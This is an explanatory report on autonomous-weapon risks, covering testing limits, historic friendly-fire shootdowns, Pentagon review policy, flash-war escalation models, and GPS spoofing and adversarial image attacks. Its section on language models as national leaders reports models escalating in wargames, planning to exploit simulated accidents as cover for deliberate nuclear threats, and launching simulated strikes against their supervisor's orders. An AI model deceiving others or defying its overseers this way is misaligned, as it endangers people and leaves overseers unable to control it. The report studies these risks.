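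The calculation also holds only if later launches resemble the trials. Suppose that a drone fails once in 10,000 launches over dry ground but once in 100 over snow, and that its developers tested it only over dry ground. If one launch in 20 takes place over snow, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. That is six times the rate in testing, and no number of trials over dry ground would have revealed it.

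A software update causes a similar problem, because the earlier trials tested a different program. A new map file leaves the old results mostly valid, but retraining the recognition software can change its answers even on images it used to get right. Testers can repeat some of the old trials to check whether anything has become worse, but they can seldom repeat all of them, especially if a new version arrives every few weeks.

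Most failures of this kind would hit something in a war zone without changing relations between governments. The few that matter for accidental escalation are those in which the weapon mistakenly hits a target belonging to another state. These are too rare for testing to measure, and the best evidence about them comes from accidents.

### Iran Air 655 and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. He ordered two missiles fired, and they killed all 290 people on board.

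The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show that the airliner was climbing steadily and broadcasting a civilian code while sailors were calling out that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the sailors expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

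In *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001), Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma pointed to a design flaw in Aegis. The system first labelled the airliner track 4474, then relabelled it 4131 and reused 4474 for a military aircraft over 100 miles away. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, a sailor told him it was descending, which was true of the military aircraft. If Fisher and Kingma are right, this was the kind of accident Perrow described, since the tracking worked and the sailor answered correctly.

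Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Many Iranians, including senior officials, believed the attack was deliberate. Iran nevertheless accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that July and launched no open attack in response.

Automation played a larger part in a shootdown during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its descent matched the software's broad criteria. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew accepted the computer's classification. They had about a minute to decide and could not consult the wider air picture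 because their main communications equipment had not yet arrived.

Two days later an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar and hit a Patriot battery, but injured no one. Then on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare them in case they had to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready.

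The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. But a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that with about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 allied sorties, the radars had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The Patriots misidentified very few of the aircraft their radars saw, so a test report that gave only classification accuracy would have looked excellent, even though the Patriots killed three airmen.

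The task force also criticised the system's largely automatic operating method and the training that had taught crews to trust the software. Its members were puzzled that the Army had seen the electronic identification perform badly in many exercises and had never fixed it. The Patriot had been in service for almost 20 years and the Army already knew about the fault, so these failures are poor evidence against rushed fielding.

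### The BrahMos launch and the aircraft lost over Kuwait

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which flew 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed no one. Two days later India acknowledged the launch and blamed it on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. The Air Force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box.

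The BrahMos had no AI that picked a target, and its automatic guidance worked, but India's explanation still changed within months from a fault in the equipment to a fault in its handling. Pakistan's military had tracked the missile from its launch and knew where it came from, but radar could not have shown that somebody had forgotten a connector. Pakistan did not fire back, though it complained that India had not used the hotline between the two countries to warn it.

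In the most recent case, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026), a statement from the American command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* ("Three US F-15Es were destroyed by friendly fire"; Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service also lists the aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

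People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that they suspected a Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot aboard, although the phrase "air defences" suggests a missile battery, perhaps an automatic one. A former US Air Force pilot thought the crews' survival pointed to a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report citing an American official who said that one pilot had fired three missiles. That detail was still uncorroborated in June, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026).

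Nobody has explained publicly why the pilot did not recognise the aircraft. Both types carry equipment that exchanges friend-or-foe codes, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), but it is unclear whether the American jets had theirs switched on. The former pilot said that even without a friendly code, the Kuwaiti should have looked at the aircraft and seen a hostile act before firing. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before.

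Iran at first claimed to have shot down the F-15Es itself. Then in June, three masked men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from below 50 feet, and that the confusion had led the Kuwaitis to fire on their allies. This is plausible, but Iran has an obvious interest in saying it. Washington knew by the afternoon that it was friendly fire and thanked Kuwait for its help, but the same incident could have caused a crisis between two countries on worse terms.

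As far as the public evidence shows, none of these accidents involved AI, meaning software that learns from data. Automation was the most important cause in the Patriot case. On the *Vincennes*, people misread information that automation supplied, and people also seem to have made the mistaken decisions in the BrahMos and Kuwait cases. These cases therefore do not support the idea that people reliably prevent such errors. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) compared Kuwait with a 1994 incident in which American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, after both electronic and visual identification had failed. A well-tested machine might have done better in either case.

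Haste in deciding whether to shoot contributed to most of these accidents. The men on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot battery had minutes or less to decide. Autonomous weapons could reduce that pressure if they let a force lose a cheap drone rather than fire on an unknown aircraft. They could also increase it by attacking faster than a crew can check. Whether governments are rushing the weapons into service is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on reviews and tests.

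### Reviews and testing at the Pentagon

Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to design autonomous weapons so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what level is appropriate. Three of the Defense Department's most senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve it before the military fields it.

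For the second review, developers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. These rules address several of the failures above, and retesting after an update addresses one that a single approval would miss.

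The directive does not require the senior review for drones whose operator selects the target, or for supervised defences such as a ship's gun. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive has never banned autonomous weapons, although people often assume it has.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's 2023 rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon seems not to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

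The order could support either looser or stricter rules. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test, evaluate and verify their AI systems, and it asks, within 120 days, for standard methods of doing so. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order also requires autonomous systems to respect the chain of command. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April goes further in one respect. According to NDTV, it anticipates that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

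Meanwhile the Pentagon has fewer people to carry out checks. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from about 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to give it an independent judgement of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the tests, so he could cut the office without cancelling any trials. But the cut reduces independent scrutiny of how the services design the trials and report the results, which is most valuable when a service badly wants the weapon.

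The Pentagon also shrank the teams that work to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. In a study summarised by the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, links both sets of cuts to rising spending on autonomous systems and warns that weapons may reach combat without enough laboratory testing. Civilian-harm staff help planners locate schools and hospitals, and they find out after a strike what it hit. They do not test weapons, but without their findings no one can correct the weapon or the plan.

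The revised targeting doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm, so the policy looks less one-sided than it would from the staff cuts alone. The doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not attribute the strike to AI or to the cuts, so it would be a mistake to use the strike as evidence about either.

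The approval of new weapons is also speeding up. In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command is also to develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and the Army wants to field autonomous artillery and missile systems by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review. A Senate bill would let a similar command run its own operational tests. That might produce more realistic trials, but the organisation responsible for spreading the weapons would also judge whether they work.

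This evidence shows that the United States is weakening some of its checks, but not yet that more weapons are failing. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, also expects competition to cut testing short, but she gives no failure rates. The Pentagon has published no failure rates for comparing hurried weapons with others.

The nearest thing to direct evidence that haste makes failure likelier comes from the US Navy's drone boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a test off California and another had run into it and over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it. The Pentagon had pushed the programme forward quickly, and people familiar with it blamed software failures and human error. But these accidents happened in testing, where developers are supposed to find faults. They would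 be stronger evidence against haste if the Navy had fielded the boats without fixing the faults.

### Combat as a test

Hegseth argued for speed in a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Ukraine is good evidence for this. Drone makers there talk to soldiers daily and can send out new software within weeks. A developer who waited for a perfect test would have been preparing for jammers that the Russians no longer used. Bondar, the analyst who described the Zaporizhzhia strike as a first, estimated in a 2025 study that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

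Combat also provides far more trials than any test range. If a fault appears once in 100 launches, an army that launches 1,000 drones is almost certain to see it. If developers fix each fault as it appears, an unreliable weapon fielded early may become more reliable within a few months than one that spent those months in trials. This is a convincing reply to the critics of haste when the faults are common.

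A thousand launches are much less likely to reveal a rare fault than a common one. A fault that appears once in 100,000 launches has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000. Frequent software updates also leave less evidence about each version. An army that launches 10,000 drones a month and updates the software every fortnight has about 5,000 launches of each version. Even if none fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 6 in 10,000, and the count starts again with the next update. The weapon probably improves on average, but nobody can be sure that the latest update has not introduced a new fault.

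Learning from combat also depends on seeing what happened. A pilot with a video link knows when a drone has missed, but when a drone designed to lose contact hits the wrong truck, there may be no record unless somebody sends a piloted drone to look, as a Ukrainian unit reportedly did near Bakhmut. The soldiers who launched it may even count the strike as a success. Developers are therefore likely to learn about misses faster than about attacks on the wrong target, which are the ones that could draw in another state.

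The US Navy has tried rapid revision too. Janes reported that engineers adjusted Aegis radars in real time to cope with conditions in the Red Sea and attacks from Yemen. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier. There is no evidence that the adjustments caused this mistake, and they may have prevented others, but they did not stop the crew from misidentifying the jet.

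Steckler wants modernised testing, with clear minimum requirements and teams that try to break a weapon before it reaches soldiers. That would catch more of the faults that are otherwise discovered too late, in combat. In 1991 programmers had already corrected the Patriot's clock when the Scud hit Dhahran, but the new software arrived a day after the attack.

Even plentiful evidence from combat does not help if the organisation responsible for a weapon refuses to accept it. The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo entered the Second World War with almost no live testing, partly because each one cost about $10,000. It ran too deep, and its detonators often exploded early or failed to explode. Submarine captains reported these faults from the first weeks of the war, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the torpedo, blamed their aim. The Navy took until late 1943 to correct the main faults.

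## Could opposing machines escalate before people can stop them?

An army cannot test its drones against software that an enemy keeps secret, so two countries' autonomous weapons may meet for the first time in a crisis, when nobody knows how they will react to each other. If both sides have programmed their weapons to return fire immediately, one mistaken shot could start a long exchange of fire before anyone could intervene. Writers on the subject call this a flash war, after the flash crashes in which trading programs have driven share prices down within minutes.

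### The flash-war argument

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer described how a flash war might start in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). In their scenario, two swarms of armed drones operate close together during a severe crisis. The swarm that fires second may lose many of its drones, so both governments have a reason to program their swarms to react to the first sign of an attack. Then one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, and the swarm fires. The other swarm detects a real attack and fires back.

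Scharre disputes that there is an AI arms race, but he thinks there could be a race for speed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he compared it to high-frequency trading, in which each firm has to react faster because its competitors do. He described a front where thousands of drones on each side respond to one another. Commanders could change the drones' general instructions but could not intervene in individual fights. He expects warfare to take decades to reach this point. Cyberattacks may reach it sooner, because nothing has to cross a battlefield.

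Speed could also cause escalation even when people make every decision. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government that fears losing a conventional war very quickly may adopt riskier nuclear plans. It may prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to launch without further orders. Either plan makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if no machine controls a nuclear weapon.

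### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known flash crash happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. According to the two American market regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, it began at 2.32 p.m., when an investment company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts' price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased trading volume, so the company's program sold faster.

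In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes and at its lowest was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day. At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price then steadied and began to recover. Some shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and a few sold for a cent. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3 p.m., and the authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

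In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel. Prosecutors said that this had contributed to the crash, but economists still disagree about how much it mattered. In both the regulators' and the prosecutors' accounts, programs following rules that made sense to their owners together produced a result that hardly any of them wanted, and there is no obvious reason why weapons could not do the same.

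But markets have safeguards that war lacks. The exchange in Chicago could stop every trader at once because all the orders for the contract passed through its computers. No one has that power over two armies, and as Scharre told Rodriguez, war has no good way to call a timeout. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade. Falling prices also attract buyers who hope to profit from a recovery, and their buying helps prices recover, but an army that sees its enemy weakening may attack harder.

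Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. An order to sell arrives in milliseconds, whereas a drone flying at 100 km an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 km. Armies also have a limited number of weapons, and replacing them takes much longer than placing another order to sell.

### How strongly and how fast

A simple model helps separate the strength of each side's response from its speed. Suppose that state A answers each attack with *a* times the force state B just used, and that B answers with *b* times the force A just used. Each exchange, in which both sides answer once, multiplies the force by *a* × *b*, so *n* exchanges multiply it by (*a* × *b*)ⁿ. The values below are invented.

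| A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Change per exchange | Violence after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | × 1.32 | 16 times the starting level |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | × 0.96 | About two thirds |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | × 1 | Unchanged |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | × 0.9 | About a third |

Violence grows only if *a* × *b* is greater than 1, so either side can stop the growth alone if it is restrained enough. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.8, the fight dies down even though A always hits back harder than it was hit.

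The formula does not include speed, so the violence reaches the same level whether each answer takes 12 hours or one second. Ten exchanges would take ten days in the first case and 20 seconds in the second. The rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire and how much force they may use, determine that level. Fast machines with cautious rules would calm a fight quickly, while human commanders with aggressive rules could escalate one over several weeks.

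Fast exchanges can leave governments no time to change the rules. Suppose the multipliers are 1.2 and 1.1, so the violence quadruples after five exchanges. If both governments notice and lower the multipliers to 0.9 and 1.0, then after five more exchanges the violence is about 2.4 times its starting level instead of 16 times. They can do this easily if the first five exchanges took five days, but not if they took ten seconds.

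Mistakes can raise a multiplier above what a government intended. If each side programs its weapons to respond with 95 per cent of the force they receive, the violence should decline. But if the sensors on both sides overestimate every attack by 10 per cent, the real multipliers are 1.045, and after each side has responded ten times the violence has grown to 2.4 times its starting level, even though neither government's rules are aggressive.

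In the model, violence grows forever, which is impossible because each side has a limited number of drones. If each side has 200 and B starts with a single drone, A runs out in the fifteenth exchange, given multipliers of 1.2 and 1.1. At one second per response, that takes about half a minute. But if the swarms are 10 km apart and each drone needs six minutes to arrive, even ten exchanges take two hours. Senior officers would probably have heard about the fighting by then and could order their side to stop. A flash war between drones therefore requires forces that are already very close together, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario.

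### Petrov's decision

The standard example of a human pause is Stanislav Petrov's decision on the night of 26 September 1983. Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction. He had a "funny feeling", according to Rodriguez, and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches, an error much like the one Altmann and Sauer imagined.

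In the model's terms, Petrov answered an apparent attack with a multiplier of zero. He could do so because he considered what an American attack would be meant to achieve, which Oko could not do. Programmers could have given the computer a rule that five missiles are too few to be a real attack, but only if they had foreseen the case. Scharre points out that an AI system would face a related problem, because there is no data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train it on.

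It is probably too strong to say, as Rodriguez does, that a report of an attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited to see whether ground radars confirmed the missiles. It is also unclear how many officers would have done what he did. Petrov later said he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders. A pause gives people a chance to notice a mistake, but they may not take it. The crew of the *Vincennes* also had a few minutes to think before they shot down an airliner.

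### RAND's wargame

Researchers cannot experiment on a real crisis, so they use games. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed a wargame in which the United States and its Asian allies confronted China. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and the human players could decide how much freedom to give them.

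The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signalled resolve by setting their machines to act more freely. This is worrying because governments want to look determined when a crisis is getting worse, which is also when a mistaken shot would do the most harm. The researchers also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

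This was a single game, and its designers had to decide how weapons that do not yet exist would behave. The game illustrates how people might misuse such weapons, but it cannot show how likely a flash war is.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can repeat a simulation much more often if computers play all the parts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave the roles to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. In the instructions, the researchers wrote that the actions would have real-world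 consequences and did not mention a simulation.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios, one with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no initial conflict. All five showed some escalation, and most escalated even without an initial conflict. The models tended to build up their countries' arms, and in rare cases one chose to use nuclear weapons. The researchers cautioned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

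Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how much such details matter. They repeated the scenario that starts without a conflict, using one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each version. They kept Rivera and colleagues' scoring, which runs from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. First they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In other runs they kept the original temperature and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

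| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model told to plan how to avoid unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model told to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. Their results show that the earlier findings depended heavily on the set-up, but they are weaker evidence that the models are safe. With the original prompt, the model took about six nuclear actions over ten runs, and with the de-escalation prompt it took none. As with weapons trials, ten runs without a nuclear strike do not rule out a strike in about one run in four. The scores also don't measure whether a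 country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Since a few words made the model calmer, different wording could presumably make it more aggressive.

Elbaum and Panter describe research by Jensen and colleagues, who tested seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios. Some models chose escalation far more often than others, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

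*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

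At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reported that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". That is misleading, because 95 per cent is the share of games in which either player used a nuclear weapon at least once. GPT-5.2, for example, used one in 64 per cent of its games. Only three strategic nuclear wars occurred, and a model deliberately chose only one of them.

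The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidental escalation. Whenever a player chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. At 10 per cent, a player who takes ten such actions has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into a strategic nuclear war.

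Only the player who had the accident knew it was one. That player could have said so publicly, but Payne quotes models that planned to exploit the accident instead. One wrote that its accident might serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An opponent who had learned to expect this would have good reason to doubt a sincere explanation.

Payne's rules favoured escalation. On each turn, territory generally went to the player who had taken the more severe action, and a player with a large enough lead won the game outright. A threat to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The prompts also encouraged escalation. Players read in one that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and in another that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Real leaders sometimes believe such things, but they can also question them,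 negotiate or wait for better information. A model that escalated under these conditions may simply have been playing the game well.

The effect of deadlines may be the most useful result. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, mostly because it held back, but won six of eight with one. Payne suggests that its safety training makes it restrained until a deadline means that restraint would bring defeat. He concedes that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have thought it much less dangerous than it was in the others.

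None of this shows whether people would have done better. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Newer models still have this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues in which some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were not reliably safer. These studies are a good reason not to put a language model in command, but we cannot use them to estimate the probability of a war between governments that have not done so.

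### What machines are allowed to decide

No flash war has been recorded, although navies have had automatic guns for decades. This is only mildly reassuring, because a ship's gun shoots at the incoming missile rather than at whoever fired it, which gives the enemy's machines little to respond to. Scharre also notes that armed forces have seldom used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat. Russia and Ukraine both have drones that can select targets, but they were already at war when they acquired them, so their experience cannot show whether such drones would start a war between countries at peace.

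A stronger objection is that machines have authority only over tactics. A swarm can fight another swarm, but it cannot mobilise an army or declare war. Even if a clash lasted only half a minute, the two governments would then have to decide whether to continue, and they might well accept the loss of some drones rather than fight on. This makes a full-scale war without a human decision very unlikely. A war that begins with a clash between machines is harder to rule out, because leaders would be deciding after an attack that looked deliberate, and perhaps after their own machines had hit a crewed ship.

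No government is known to have given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that none is likely to, because political leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives. An American law for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions, though a government would be unlikely to publicize such a project.

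Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power will show the same restraint. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. The precedent is imperfect because people would still have made the decision to launch. By most accounts, as Horowitz describes them, the system would have passed that authority to local commanders if the general staff did not respond. But it shows that a government may loosen its control if it fears that a first strike would leave it unable to retaliate. Horowitz expects automation to appeal most to countries with this fear, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

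Even when a person makes the decision, they may not have enough time to make it. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and decide how to respond. Hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could reduce that to less than ten minutes. Leaders in a hurry also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

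AI advice can have the same effect in conventional war. Vision of Humanity claims that in several recent conflicts AI has cut the time needed to review and authorise a strike from about a day to about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure matches disputed reports about Israel's Lavender system, so it may not hold more widely. The site also says that American forces made 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 48 seconds. The strike rate alone does not measure how carefully people checked the targets, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners may have chosen most of them before the war began.

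Faster machines could also give leaders more time. If AI recognised a missile launch earlier, Horowitz argues, a government could spend the extra minutes checking whether the warning was real. But it might not do so. He cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

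## How can an enemy deceive or redirect a weapon?

A drone acts on whatever its antennas and cameras pick up, so an enemy can influence it from a distance. The enemy can jam its radio link or satellite navigation, send false signals that mislead it about its position (spoofing), confuse its recognition software with decoys or by changing how objects look, or take over its controls or software. In 2026, drones that Ukraine had sent against Russia came down in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Russian jamming and spoofing probably caused most of these incidents.

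### How jamming and spoofing work

A jammer can block a drone's radio link, cutting off the operator's video and controls, or block its satellite navigation, leaving the drone unable to determine its position. The drone's computer detects the loss of either signal, so its programmers can prepare for it, for example by making the drone turn back or hold its last heading.

A spoofed receiver still gets a signal that seems normal. Satellite navigation depends on timing (WTOP News, *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026). Satellites about 20,000 km away broadcast precise time signals, and the receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, to get its distance from that satellite. Its clock is slightly wrong, which changes every distance by the same amount. The receiver therefore needs four satellites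 to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error.

The calculation is easier to follow in one dimension. Suppose a receiver is on a straight 60 km road with a transmitter at each end. If it is *x* km from the first transmitter and its clock error adds *e* km to every distance it measures, the two measurements are *d*₁ = *x* + *e* and *d*₂ = 60 − *x* + *e*. Subtracting one from the other removes the clock error and gives *x* = (60 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. If the measurements are 21 and 41 km, the receiver is 20 km along the road and its clock error adds 1 km to each distance.

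Suppose a false copy of the first signal arrives ten microseconds late. The first measurement rises by 3 km to 24 km, and the receiver calculates that it is 21.5 km along the road, although it has not moved. The receiver can't detect the mistake from these measurements, because two measurements always fit two unknowns exactly. Real receivers usually pick up more than four satellites and can check whether the extra distances agree. That check can expose one false signal, but not a complete set of false signals that agree with one another.

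The autopilot then steers a wrong course based on the false position. Suppose a drone is flying north and its false position drifts east at 5 metres per second. The autopilot steers west to cancel the apparent drift, and after an hour the drone is 18 km west of its route. No alarm goes off, because the autopilot compares the planned route with the reported position, and the two agree. Lrytas' *„Politico“: klastingas V. Putino planas Baltijos šalyse subliuško* (2026) ("Politico: Putin's cunning plan in the Baltic states fell flat") describes how Russian spoofing could send a Ukrainian drone into a neighbouring country in this way.

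In 2013, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to misdirect a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's cooperation and without setting off an alarm. The ship appeared to be drifting off course, and each correction the crew made took it further from its real route.

### Decoys and altered appearance

Even a drone that knows its position may attack the wrong thing if it chooses targets by camera. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable and wooden decoys, which can fool human pilots as well as software. Small changes to an image that would not confuse a person can also make recognition software identify an object as something completely different.

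Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white strips on a stop sign for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). The target software classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 85 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. Another team made a plastic turtle that software classified as a rifle from most angles. The second error is more worrying in a weapon, because it could lead the weapon to attack something harmless.

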